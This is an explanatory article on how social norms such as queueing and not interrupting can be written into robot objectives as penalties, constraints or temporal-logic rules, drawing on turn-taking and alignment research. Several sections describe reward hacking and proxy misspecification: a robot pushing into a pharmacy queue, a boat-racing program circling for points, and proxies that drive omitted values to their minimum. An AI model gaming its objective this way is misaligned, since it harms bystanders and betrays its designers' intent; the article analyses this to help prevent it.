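# Social norms as constraints and penalties in robot objectives

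## Robot objectives, social norms and turn-taking

A robot objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores what a robot does. Engineers write the rule, and a planning or training procedure looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. A social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which other people uphold by their reactions. Examples include waiting in line and letting someone finish a sentence. An objective that scores only finished tasks leaves out such norms, but engineers can add them in two main ways, as penalties or as constraints. A penalty subtracts points for each violation, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. A constraint sets a limit on violations that applies however much the robot would gain on the task by exceeding it.

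A robot might work at the front desk of a clinic, answering visitors' questions aloud and fetching forms and parcels from a storeroom. Visitors queue at the desk while other people cross the room behind them. By convention, the robot should not talk over a visitor, serve people out of order or drive through the queue with a parcel.

### How an objective directs a robot

A robot's state is its situation at one moment, including where it stands, what it carries, who is in the queue and who is speaking. An action is anything the robot can do next, such as moving a step, starting to speak or staying silent. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which may select a single action or assign probabilities to several. After each step, the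 robot receives a reward, a single number that measures how well it is doing.

Suppose the robot has to fetch a parcel. The engineer awards 10 points for delivery and subtracts 1 point per step to encourage speed. A short route through a side door takes 6 steps, for a total of 4 points, and a long route takes 9 steps, for a total of 1. But the side door is sometimes locked, and the robot can find that out only by going there. If it is locked, the robot takes 3 steps to the door, 3 back and 9 along the long route, for a total of 10 − 15 = −5. If the door is open four times in five, trying it first brings an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−5) = 2.2 points, which is called the expected total reward. This is more than the 1 point for the long route, so the best policy is to try the side door first. If the door is open less than two times in three, the best policy is to take the long route.

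The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from then on. The robot loses 1 point for each step, whether or not the step ends at a locked door, but a robot in front of a locked door still has 12 steps to go, and the value of its state is −2. Under a good policy, the robot chooses actions based on value, not just the reward for the next step.

Planning computes a policy in advance from a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Dynamic programming, the classical method, starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It needs an accurate model, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, since *n* variables with *M* possible values each give *M* to the power *n* states to evaluate at every stage. Reinforcement learning can work without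 a model made in advance. The robot observes the state, acts, receives a reward and observes the new state, and over many rounds its policy shifts towards the actions that led to high total rewards. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, the learner has to try unfamiliar actions to discover good ones, and when a reward arrives late it is hard to tell which earlier action earned it. The side door is an easy planning problem, but conversation is harder because nobody has an exact model of when a hesitating visitor will start talking again. Trial and error at a real desk has its own drawback, because the robot's mistakes while exploring affect real visitors.

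### What counts as a social norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of whether AI agents can learn unfamiliar norms, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions such as frowns, complaints or reprimands. On this definition, a violation remains physically possible. The reception robot can drive through a gap in the queue as easily as around the end of it and deliver the parcel either way, so it cannot infer the norm from the layout of the room or its progress on the task. The content of a norm can also be arbitrary. A queue that bends left along the wall works no better than one that bends right, but people will still complain if a newcomer joins at the wrong end.

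Laws resemble social norms but are enforced differently. An institution with authority enforces a law, for instance with fines, while the community enforces a social norm directly. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) notes that the community's sanctions mostly lower the offender's standing. Reading a patient's diagnosis aloud may be illegal, while calling across the waiting room is only rude. Safety requirements, such as a cap on the speed of the robot's arm near people, exist to prevent injury and apply even where no one would object to a violation. Keeping one's distance can be both a safety requirement and a social norm, since passing ten centimetres from someone is dangerous at full speed but only unpleasant at a crawl.

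*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and enough demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is a habit rather than a norm because they don't demand it of others, as they do with getting in line to order.

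One person's preference is narrower still. A regular visitor may like the robot to use her first name, and the robot may do well to remember it, but her preference doesn't apply to the man behind her. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It calls behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it, and puts behaviour that is appropriate because of the history of a particular relationship in a separate class. In a plain reward function, other people's personal preferences and the norms of a community both simply change the score, and Malle and colleagues point out that the function does not separate the two without further structure.

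Li and colleagues include observable sanctions in their definition of a norm, whereas Malle and colleagues require only that people demand compliance. This difference matters in practice whenever a visitor minds an interruption but doesn't show it. A robot can, in principle, detect sanctions, but if it attends only to them, it will miss whatever people tolerate in silence.

Norms also depend on place. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library and a restaurant, and asked some of them what one is supposed to do there and others what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Seventy of the 80 prescriptions and 37 of the 80 prohibitions appeared for only one scene. These counts probably overstate how much norms vary by place, because participants had a minute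 to type whatever came to mind. A second group, shown ready-made norms, accepted about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes. Even so, a list of norms written for a library would suit a clinic's reception desk poorly.

### How people take turns at talking

Researchers have described the norms of conversation in unusual detail. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, worked from recordings of natural talk. They treated conversation as one of many turn-taking systems, including the serving of customers at a business, for which people use queues. A queue fixes the order of turns in advance, while speakers in a conversation settle the order, length and content of their turns as they go.

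A turn, in their account, consists of units: a word, a phrase, a clause or a sentence. Listeners can tell roughly where a unit will end while it is still under way. Each possible end is a transition-relevance place, a point where the speaker may change. At that point the following rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for example by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
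2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on, and the same rules apply at the next possible end.

The floor is the right to speak at a given moment, and one party normally holds it (one formal model distinguishes six states of the floor). A robot cuts in when it starts to speak while the visitor still holds the floor. If the visitor says "I have an appointment at three with the physiotherapist", a robot that starts after "I have an" has clearly cut in. One that starts after "three" is less clearly at fault, because the sentence could have ended there. Sacks and colleagues observe that people regularly talk over each other in this way when a speaker adds optional words after a possible ending. Silence can also violate the rules. When a visitor asks where the toilets are, the first rule requires the robot to answer.

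Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, call interruption "a sanctionable breach of social mores", so the rule against it fits the definition of a social norm. They also measured how closely people follow turn-taking rules in 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours in total. Exactly one person was speaking 77% of the time, nobody 19.2%, and both 3.8%.

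The silence between one speaker giving up the floor and the next starting to talk typically lasts about 0.2 seconds. Levinson and Torreira estimate that a person needs at least 0.6 seconds to prepare even a single word, so listeners must predict the end of a turn and plan their reply before it comes. A machine that waits for silence cannot keep up. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (Skantze and Irfan, 2025) gives an example in which a robot with a conventional system starts its reply almost 2.5 seconds after the person has stopped. Shortening the wait does not solve the problem, because people also pause in the middle of their turns, and the length of a silence is a poor guide to whether the floor is free. Levinson and Torreira cite measurements in which silences within one speaker's talk were on average about 0.14 seconds longer than silences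 between speakers.

People also read meaning into slow replies. In human conversation, a gap of 0.7 seconds or more tends to precede an unwelcome response, such as a refusal. A visitor who interprets a robot's delay the same way may take it as reluctance or as a sign that the question made no sense.

The figure of 0.2 seconds is typical, but not everyone meets it. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid overlap and keep silences short. Each language's average gap was within 0.25 seconds of the overall mean. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 0.059 seconds. Gaps also vary among speakers of the same language. In *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts*, Wehrle,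 Spaniol and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 pairs of German speakers face to face. The median interval between speakers, with overlaps counted as negative gaps, was 0.149 seconds in the non-autistic pairs and 0.307 seconds in the autistic pairs. Gaps were also longer when the pairs worked on a task than when they chatted, and talk at a reception desk is mostly about a task. A reply time that suits one visitor may be too quick for another.

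Overlap, when two parties speak at once, often violates no norm. In the telephone conversations, 30.1% of speaker changes involved overlap, most commonly of about a tenth of a second. Levinson and Torreira examined 200 overlaps by hand and found that 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. A backchannel is a short listener signal, such as "mhm", that does not claim the floor, and many researchers do not count it as a turn. Other overlaps occur when two people start together after a silence, and one of them usually stops. Sacks and colleagues count stopping in this way among the turn-taking system's own repairs.

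Casual talk can be messier than these figures suggest. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reports on a small German corpus in which 24% of the speech segments came from stretches where both people talked in parallel, apparently without trouble. It is unknown whether this is common elsewhere. Either way, a rule against all overlap would forbid much ordinary, friendly conversation, including the "mhm" a robot might use to show that it is listening.

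### A norm as a penalty or a constraint

Let the task reward cover answered questions, delivered items and time spent, and let *v* be 1 on any step where the robot cuts in and 0 otherwise. The norm against cutting in can then enter the objective in either of these forms:

- **Penalty:** maximise the expected total of (task reward − *λv*), where *λ* is the price of one cut-in.
- **Constraint:** maximise the expected total task reward, subject to an expected number of cut-ins no greater than *d*.

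Li and colleagues use the penalty form in NormGym, but they subtract *λ* for each sanction the agent receives rather than for each violation. This makes no difference in their simulated world, because every violation immediately brings a sanction. It would matter at a reception desk, where a polite visitor might stop talking when the robot interrupts and let it carry on. The visitor has imposed no sanction, so a robot scored on sanctions would receive no penalty.

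If the penalty *λ* is 5 points, a cut-in that saves six steps still raises the total by 1 point. Under a constraint with the limit *d* set at zero, no amount of time saved can justify a cut-in. An engineer may also set *d* at, say, one cut-in per hundred conversations. This gives the robot a small allowance for mistakes, which faster service cannot increase. Finding a policy that meets such a limit takes additional mathematics.

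## Why a robot breaks norms that its objective leaves out

If the penalty *λ* for a violation is zero, the objective measures only task performance. A planner that finds the best policy will then break a norm if following it lowers the task score, may break it if following it leaves the score unchanged, and will follow it if doing so raises the score.

### Norms that cost points, cost nothing or earn points

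Suppose the reception robot also collects prescriptions from the clinic's pharmacy counter, where patients queue. It earns 10 points for each prescription and loses 0.1 points per second. Waiting its turn takes 60 seconds, so it nets only 4 points. If it pushes in, it avoids the wait and keeps all 10, so the best policy is to push in. The patients behind it wait longer, but the objective doesn't count their time. The engineer can change the result by adding a penalty of more than 6 points for pushing in. That threshold is the number of seconds saved multiplied by the points lost per second, so a longer queue raises it.

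People's reactions can also make the robot lose more points for pushing in. Suppose the pharmacist sometimes spends 20 seconds sending the robot to the back of the queue, where it waits the usual 60 seconds. The robot then loses 2 + 6 = 8 points. If this happens with probability *p*, the robot loses an average of 8*p* points by pushing in and 6 by waiting, so it pushes in unless the pharmacist sends it back more than three times in four. Frowns and muttering don't affect its choice because they don't slow it down.

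NormGym's simulated world contains this conflict by design, since the shortest path breaks a norm. A planner that ignores norms finishes every task there but never complies. Li and colleagues also trained two neural networks by reinforcement learning without penalties. On the layout used in training, the networks finished 100% and 98.3% of tasks, but their joint success, the share of trials in which the network finished the task without a violation, was only 6.7% and 8.7%.

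Following other norms doesn't make the robot any worse at its task. If the routes through the visitors' queue and around it are equally long, both are optimal. The robot might go around the queue every day or cut through it every day, depending on something as trivial as which route the software lists first. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define a reward function as misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies breaks an expectation of the user, for example by entering a place the user wanted the robot to avoid. By this definition, the objective is misspecified even if the robot happens to go around the queue.

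A penalty of 0.01 points would break the tie. But exact ties are uncommon, and if the route through the queue is one second shorter, the robot will take it every time to save 0.1 points. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an agent might disrupt its surroundings "if doing so provides even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

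Finally, following some norms helps with the task. A robot that interrupts a visitor after "I have an" can't answer, because it has too little of the request. Even without a penalty for interrupting, it will listen while listening is useful. Once it can predict the rest of the request with enough confidence, waiting for the visitor to finish only delays its answer, so it interrupts.

### Why engineers leave norms out

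An engineer who sees the robot push in can add a penalty for it, but a reception desk has many norms, and nobody has a full list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. The parties cannot foresee every situation, planning and drafting each clause takes effort, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Reward functions are incomplete for the same reasons. Engineers overlook some situations, skip others to save work, and have no workable way to measure some of what matters, such as whether a visitor felt rushed.

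Contracts between people still work because the parties don't rely on the text alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The text doesn't mention rotten peas, but the buyer isn't agreeing to pay for them. Culture and law supply such implied terms. A human receptionist's contract need not mention queues for the same reason, but a planner whose reward function omits queues will assign no penalty to pushing in.

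Reward hacking means scoring well on the written objective through behaviour the designer did not want. In a well-known case from OpenAI, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The robot at the pharmacy counter is a milder case, because it does the job its designer wanted but in a way the designer would not have accepted.

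### What happens to the things a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved how severe this problem can become. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each with a minimum value. A person's utility, *U*, is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that also increases with every attribute. Having more of one attribute therefore eventually means having less of another.

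The robot has a proxy objective, which covers only *J* of the *L* attributes its designer cares about (*J* < *L*). The proxy score increases continuously with each covered attribute. The robot keeps raising this score, which approaches its highest feasible value in the long run.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a fixed state under this process, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the old state could not have been the end point.

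The person is not necessarily worse off, because the gains could outweigh the losses. Under Theorem 2, the outcome depends on the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least some utility *u* to the person. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*, however low, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any chosen *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, along with some technical requirements, are one way to meet the condition. The theorem also shows that, without compactness, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

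Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

For instance, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy score can still go up, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and utility at 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility also rose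 and then fell, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy covered.

### How well the theorems fit social norms

Theorem 1 fits norms that take time to follow. The limited resource is the robot's time. If the objective omits the time the robot spends letting others go first, the robot reduces that time to its minimum, zero, because, as in the proof, each second less of waiting frees a second for deliveries.

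Theorem 2 is harder to apply because it requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough to cancel the gains, and waiting time cannot fall below zero. A robot that never waits may annoy everyone and still leave visitors better off than having no robot would, if it is quick and useful enough.

Neither theorem covers norms that take no resources to follow, because breaking them frees none. The theorems also don't cover norms that help with the task, since a robot that stops listening too early, for example, lowers its own proxy score. The model treats attributes as continuous, but many violations are all or nothing, such as pushing into a queue. A robot also gains nothing from the time it would save by pushing in if its objective doesn't count time and no other task is waiting.

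The theorems also assume that the robot optimises its proxy as far as possible. A less capable robot may never discover that it fits through the gap in the queue. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while an agent of suitably limited capability produces valuable outcomes. Their result concerns far more powerful systems and far worse harm than bad manners at a clinic, but a robot that gets better at its task may also find more rude shortcuts. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

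Adding the missing attribute is not always enough, because an objective can include everything that matters and still weigh it wrongly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximising a proxy, or simplified measure, does harm, as when schools pursue test scores in place of education. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade attributes off differently from how people do.

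One of their examples is a restaurant robot whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The objective can increase with each of these and still be highest when the robot serves as many meals as possible and nobody is satisfied. More generally, they prove that for any state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, however little people value that state, some proxy that increases with every attribute leads there. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. An objective that includes a 5-point penalty for pushing in at the pharmacy counter is one such proxy, because the robot still pushes in even though the objective takes the queue into account.

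### Remedies that do not list every norm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy score is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This remedy is difficult to carry out because the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at fixed intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, since a robot could do great damage for a tiny gain in its proxy score before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this serves the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they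 use. For small enough changes, a higher proxy score then guarantees higher utility, and the person updates the proxy before the changes grow too large. If the robot can also hold omitted attributes constant, repeated updates lead to the best feasible state.

At the clinic, this would mean that a manager watches the robot, notices that it pushes in, and adds a penalty. This is sensible and probably close to what engineers already do, but it works only for problems that someone notices.

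Other researchers have tried something like the first remedy, using a general penalty on side effects. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, rewards the robot for its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. A robot that spills paint on a factory floor becomes less able to achieve any goal that needs a clean floor, so it incurs a penalty even though nobody wrote a rule about paint. In Turner's experiments, the penalty made agents cautious about irreversible changes even when the other tasks were randomly generated.

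A penalty on side effects is unlikely to discourage rudeness. After the robot interrupts a visitor, the furniture is where it was and the robot can still do everything it could do before. The visitor has been cut off and may feel less goodwill. The penalty would reflect this only if one of the other tasks depended on the visitor's cooperation and the robot's model of the world included the visitor's mood. Randomly generated goals are unlikely to meet those conditions. Pushing into a queue likewise makes people wait a little longer but leaves no lasting trace. Some norms also require the robot to do something, such as greet a visitor, and a penalty on side effects gives it no reason to do so.

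An objective that scores only results also leaves out norms about how the robot achieves them. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes from those that evaluate actions. A robot collecting a prescription ends up with it in its tray whether it waits in line or pushes in. To penalise pushing in, the engineer has to score the action itself or include the robot's path in the outcome.

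### Training with and without norm terms

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, tested the effect of adding norms to the reward. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross an intersection first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for time spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

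The researchers drew three principles of successful play from 3,456 games between 96 people. The outcome becomes predictable early, one player takes priority while the other yields, and the player with the better position or speed usually goes first.

They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning, with the same network and the same kinds of opponents. One agent was rewarded only for its own performance in the game. The other was also rewarded when the two players' combined score was higher, and penalised when it stayed unclear for long who would go first, or when both players pushed ahead or both held back. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15 for the agent rewarded only for its own performance and 0.05 for the agent whose reward included these norms.

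In a tournament among ten policies, the agent with norm terms had both the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its opponents. The task-only agent also had a fairly high individual score, but its combined score was notably lower. It gained partly by making its opponents worse off, much as the robot at the pharmacy counter gains by making the patients behind it worse off.

The two rewards differ in more than the norm terms because the researchers tuned them separately. The agent with norm terms had twice the penalty for collision risk (0.030 against 0.015) and a smaller reward for moving forward, so some of the drop in collisions may come from the stronger safety penalty rather than the norms. The tournament scores are better evidence that the norm terms helped, though the games were between programs, not with people.

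The result also qualifies the claim that a robot keeps norms that help with its task. Collisions counted against the task-only agent's own objective, but it did not learn to avoid them as well as the other agent did. A learner with limited training may miss some of the helpful norms that a perfect planner would find.

### Do models trained on human data already know better?

The explanation so far assumes that the robot's only information about social norms comes from its objective. Many newer robots plan with language models, which are trained on human writing and may follow norms that no engineer specified. If so, leaving a norm out of the objective would matter much less.

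*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes that each offered an acceptable and an unacceptable way to reach a goal. When the instructions did not mention the norm, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. They avoided interrupting a conversation in 68.7% of the relevant trials but waited in the queue in only 9.3%. The interruption scenes were easier in one respect, because someone else nearby was free to answer and being polite took almost no extra effort.

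The models failed far more often by missing a norm than by recognising it and putting the goal first. An automatic classifier attributed failures to missing the norm in 47.3% of all trials, and to a conflict between norm and goal in 6.8%. For Gemini 3 Pro, describing the relevant facts, such as people standing in line, without stating any rule raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. The model evidently had information about many of the norms but failed to detect that they applied. Stating the rule raised compliance across all three models to 63.8%, and the most common remaining failure was then a conflict between norm and goal. Human data alone did not make these models reliable, though later models may do better.

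Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in the crossing game. They gave five language models a neutral description of the game and had them take over from human players in recorded games. Three of the models raised the estimated risk of collision above the human level but did not get across first more often. Adding the three principles to the instructions improved coordination for all five. The researchers then trained small, fast networks to copy one of the models and had them play against people in real time. When the copied model had been given the principles, the combined score was nearly four times as high as when it had not, and 43% higher than when two people played each other.

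Learning from human data may also fail to preserve a norm once training on a task reward begins. The task-only agent in the crossing game started with a network that had learned to imitate human players, but it still played too aggressively after 256,000 further decisions scored only on its own performance.

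## Writing a convention as a rule that can be checked

Penalties and constraints both depend on *v*, which records whether the robot interrupts at a given step. Someone has to write the program that computes *v* from a record of who did what at each moment. The instruction "Do not interrupt" is enough for a human receptionist, but it leaves most of that program unspecified.

### The parts of a rule

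The engineer has to decide when the norm applies. "Whenever a visitor holds the floor" is a reasonable answer, and it covers a visitor talking to her husband as well as one talking to the robot. The norm should forbid only speech that claims the floor, so that the robot can still say "mhm". Some breaches are excusable, since few people would mind if the robot interrupted to warn them of a trolley rolling towards them. After any other breach, the robot must stop and let the visitor finish.

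A norm may protect someone other than the person the robot is addressing. In *Too Cool for School*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti wrote rules for a hospital robot that has to tell a boy, Tom, that class has started. Normally the robot speaks to him. If his roommate is asleep, the planner has to choose a quieter action, so the robot beeps and shows the message on its screen. The trial showed that a planner can follow such a rule, but it did not test whether a robot can tell when a child is asleep, because an experimenter typed in the sensor readings.

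Several researchers write rules of this kind in a small language called SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use it for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of their rules concerns interruption:

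`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

MealTime is the trigger, the event that activates the rule. InformUser is the required response, and it has a deadline. The part after "unless" is a defeater, which replaces the response if the user is busy with something the robot shouldn't interrupt. The language also uses "otherwise" for fallbacks, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

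Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. In an example from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

An exception can also block something the robot ought to do. The care robot has to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call. The exception is meant to respect the user's autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not call for the person who most needs help. Calinescu and colleagues show how a logic tool can find this error. The engineer lists what the robot must remain able to do, and the tool reports any item that the rules make impossible. They fix the rule by applying the exception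 only to a user who responds, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The reception robot's rule has a similar gap. If a visitor faints in mid-sentence, she never finishes her turn to speak, so a robot that may speak only after she does will stay silent.

### Six states of the floor

A rule about the floor needs a definition of who holds it. Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, describe a conversation between a user and a system as a movement among six states:

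| State | Who claims the floor | Who held it just before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USER | the user | (any) |
| SYSTEM | the system | (any) |
| FREE_U | nobody | the user |
| FREE_S | nobody | the system |
| BOTH_U | both | the user |
| BOTH_S | both | the system |

A simpler model would have four states: only the visitor speaks, only the robot speaks, both speak, or neither speaks. It would treat the silence after the visitor's question and the silence after the robot's question as the same state, even though the norms require the robot to answer in the first case and wait in the second.

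At each moment each party takes one of four actions. It can grab the floor, release it, keep it, or wait without claiming it. The following sequences all begin with the visitor holding the floor:

- **Normal exchange:** USER → FREE_U → SYSTEM. The visitor releases the floor while the robot waits, and then the robot grabs it while the visitor waits.
- **Cut-in that takes the floor:** USER → BOTH_U → SYSTEM. The robot grabs the floor while the visitor keeps it, and then the visitor gives way.
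- **Failed interruption:** USER → BOTH_U → USER. The robot grabs the floor while the visitor keeps it, but then the robot gives way.

In both kinds of interruption, the robot breaks the rule by grabbing the floor in the state USER. The kinds differ in what the robot does next.

Raux and Eskenazi define the states by the parties' intentions and obligations, not by sound and silence. Suppose a visitor says "I have an appointment at" and stops to look for her letter. She intends to go on, so the state is still USER, and a robot that starts talking interrupts her. A definition based on sound would permit the robot to start. The drawback of using intentions is that the robot cannot observe them and can only estimate the probability that the visitor still claims the floor. Raux and Eskenazi combine that estimate with a cost for each action in each state.

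Obligations are harder to specify. The definition also sets the state to USER when the visitor owes the robot an answer. If the robot asked for her date of birth and she didn't hear, she would owe an answer indefinitely, and repeating the question would be a cut-in. Yet Raux and Eskenazi's own examples treat the silence after a system's prompt as a free floor, which the system may take again after a while. An engineer who uses the model for a norm therefore has to set a time limit on the visitor's obligation.

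An "mhm" from the robot looks like a failed interruption, since the robot makes a sound, the visitor carries on and the robot falls silent. Raux and Eskenazi leave backchannels such as this out of the model because, by definition, they are not attempts to grab the floor. The state therefore stays USER throughout, and the robot does not break the rule. This works only if a program can tell a backchannel from the first word of a reply, and a word like "right" could be either.

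The model also has no direct transition from a state where nobody holds the floor to one where both parties do. If the robot and the visitor start speaking at the same instant, the model has to represent one of them as starting first, and a checker may then record a cut-in by the robot even though neither was at fault. Raux and Eskenazi consider such cases rare enough to ignore.

### Three rules in temporal logic

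Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. The version on finite traces applies to records that have a last step, such as one conversation or one day at the desk. At each step, every basic proposition is either true or false. For the reception robot, let *H* mean that a person holds the floor (the state is USER or BOTH_U), *R* that the robot is speaking to claim the floor, and *D* that someone is in danger. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Three rules for the robot are then:

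1. **No cut-ins:** G(*H* → ¬*R*). Whenever a person holds the floor, the robot is not speaking.
2. **No cut-ins except in danger:** G((*H* ∧ ¬*D*) → ¬*R*). Whenever a person holds the floor and nobody is in danger, the robot is not speaking.
3. **Stop at once:** G((*H* ∧ *R* ∧ ¬*D*) → X ¬*R*). If the robot has cut in without that excuse, it is silent at the next step.

In *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2018) give a delivery robot almost the same rule against cutting in, but with "the human is speaking" in place of *H*. Although the logic is exact, their formula allows the robot to start speaking in the middle of a visitor's pause, because that proposition is false whenever the visitor is silent.

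The danger exception also permits more than the engineer probably intended. While the trolley is rolling, the robot may say anything, such as the clinic's opening hours. If *W* means that the robot is giving a warning, G((*H* ∧ *R*) → (*D* ∧ *W*)) prevents this by letting the robot speak over someone only to warn of a danger. Neither version requires a warning, since a robot that stays silent while the trolley is rolling complies with both. A duty to warn needs a separate formula.

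Finite records raise a problem for the rule about stopping. If the robot cuts in on the last step, there is no next step at which it could be silent, so under the ordinary "next" operator it breaks the rule merely because the recording ended. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) also defines a "weak next", which counts as satisfied when no next step exists. X in the rule above should have this weaker meaning.

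A program can turn any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the record one step at a time and accepts it if and only if the record satisfies the formula. The automaton for the rule about stopping at once needs only three states: the robot has no pending obligation, the robot must be silent now, and the robot has broken the rule.

An engineer can also check a design before the robot interacts with anyone. Porfirio and colleagues built a tool in which a designer assembles an interaction from blocks, such as greeting and handing over a package. A model checker then searches for possible sequences of events that break a rule. In one example, the designer makes the robot say goodbye while another block prompts the person to speak, and the tool warns that the robot might talk over the reply. In a test with nine students, the five who received the tool's feedback judged more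 accurately which errors their designs contained than the four who did not, but they were no faster at fixing those errors.

### Duties that begin with a violation

A robot that never cuts in cannot break the rule about stopping after a cut-in, so joining the two rules with "and" gives a formula equivalent to the rule against cut-ins alone. A robot that cuts in and stops at once fails this formula, and so does one that cuts in and talks until the visitor gives up. If the objective scores only the combined formula, the robot has no reason to stop once it has cut in.

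Logicians call a duty of this kind, which arises only when someone has violated another duty, a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, handle it by giving each norm its own formula and penalty. Their example is a simulated merchant who must stay out of areas with bandits and, if attacked in one, must surrender the goods. When the trained merchant had to pass through one such area, it surrendered the goods, and it then avoided the next area when there was a way around it. A robot scored this way loses points for cutting in and more points for carrying on. Neufeld and colleagues had to choose the penalty sizes by trial and error. A later method, described in AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), tries to improve on this by treating each norm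 as a separate objective.

Neufeld and colleagues also had to make violations countable. A formula that begins with G is false for the whole record after a single breach, so a robot that cuts in at nine in the morning would get no further penalty for cutting in again that day. They therefore reset the automaton after each violation. Without this change, the merchant would not have avoided the second area.

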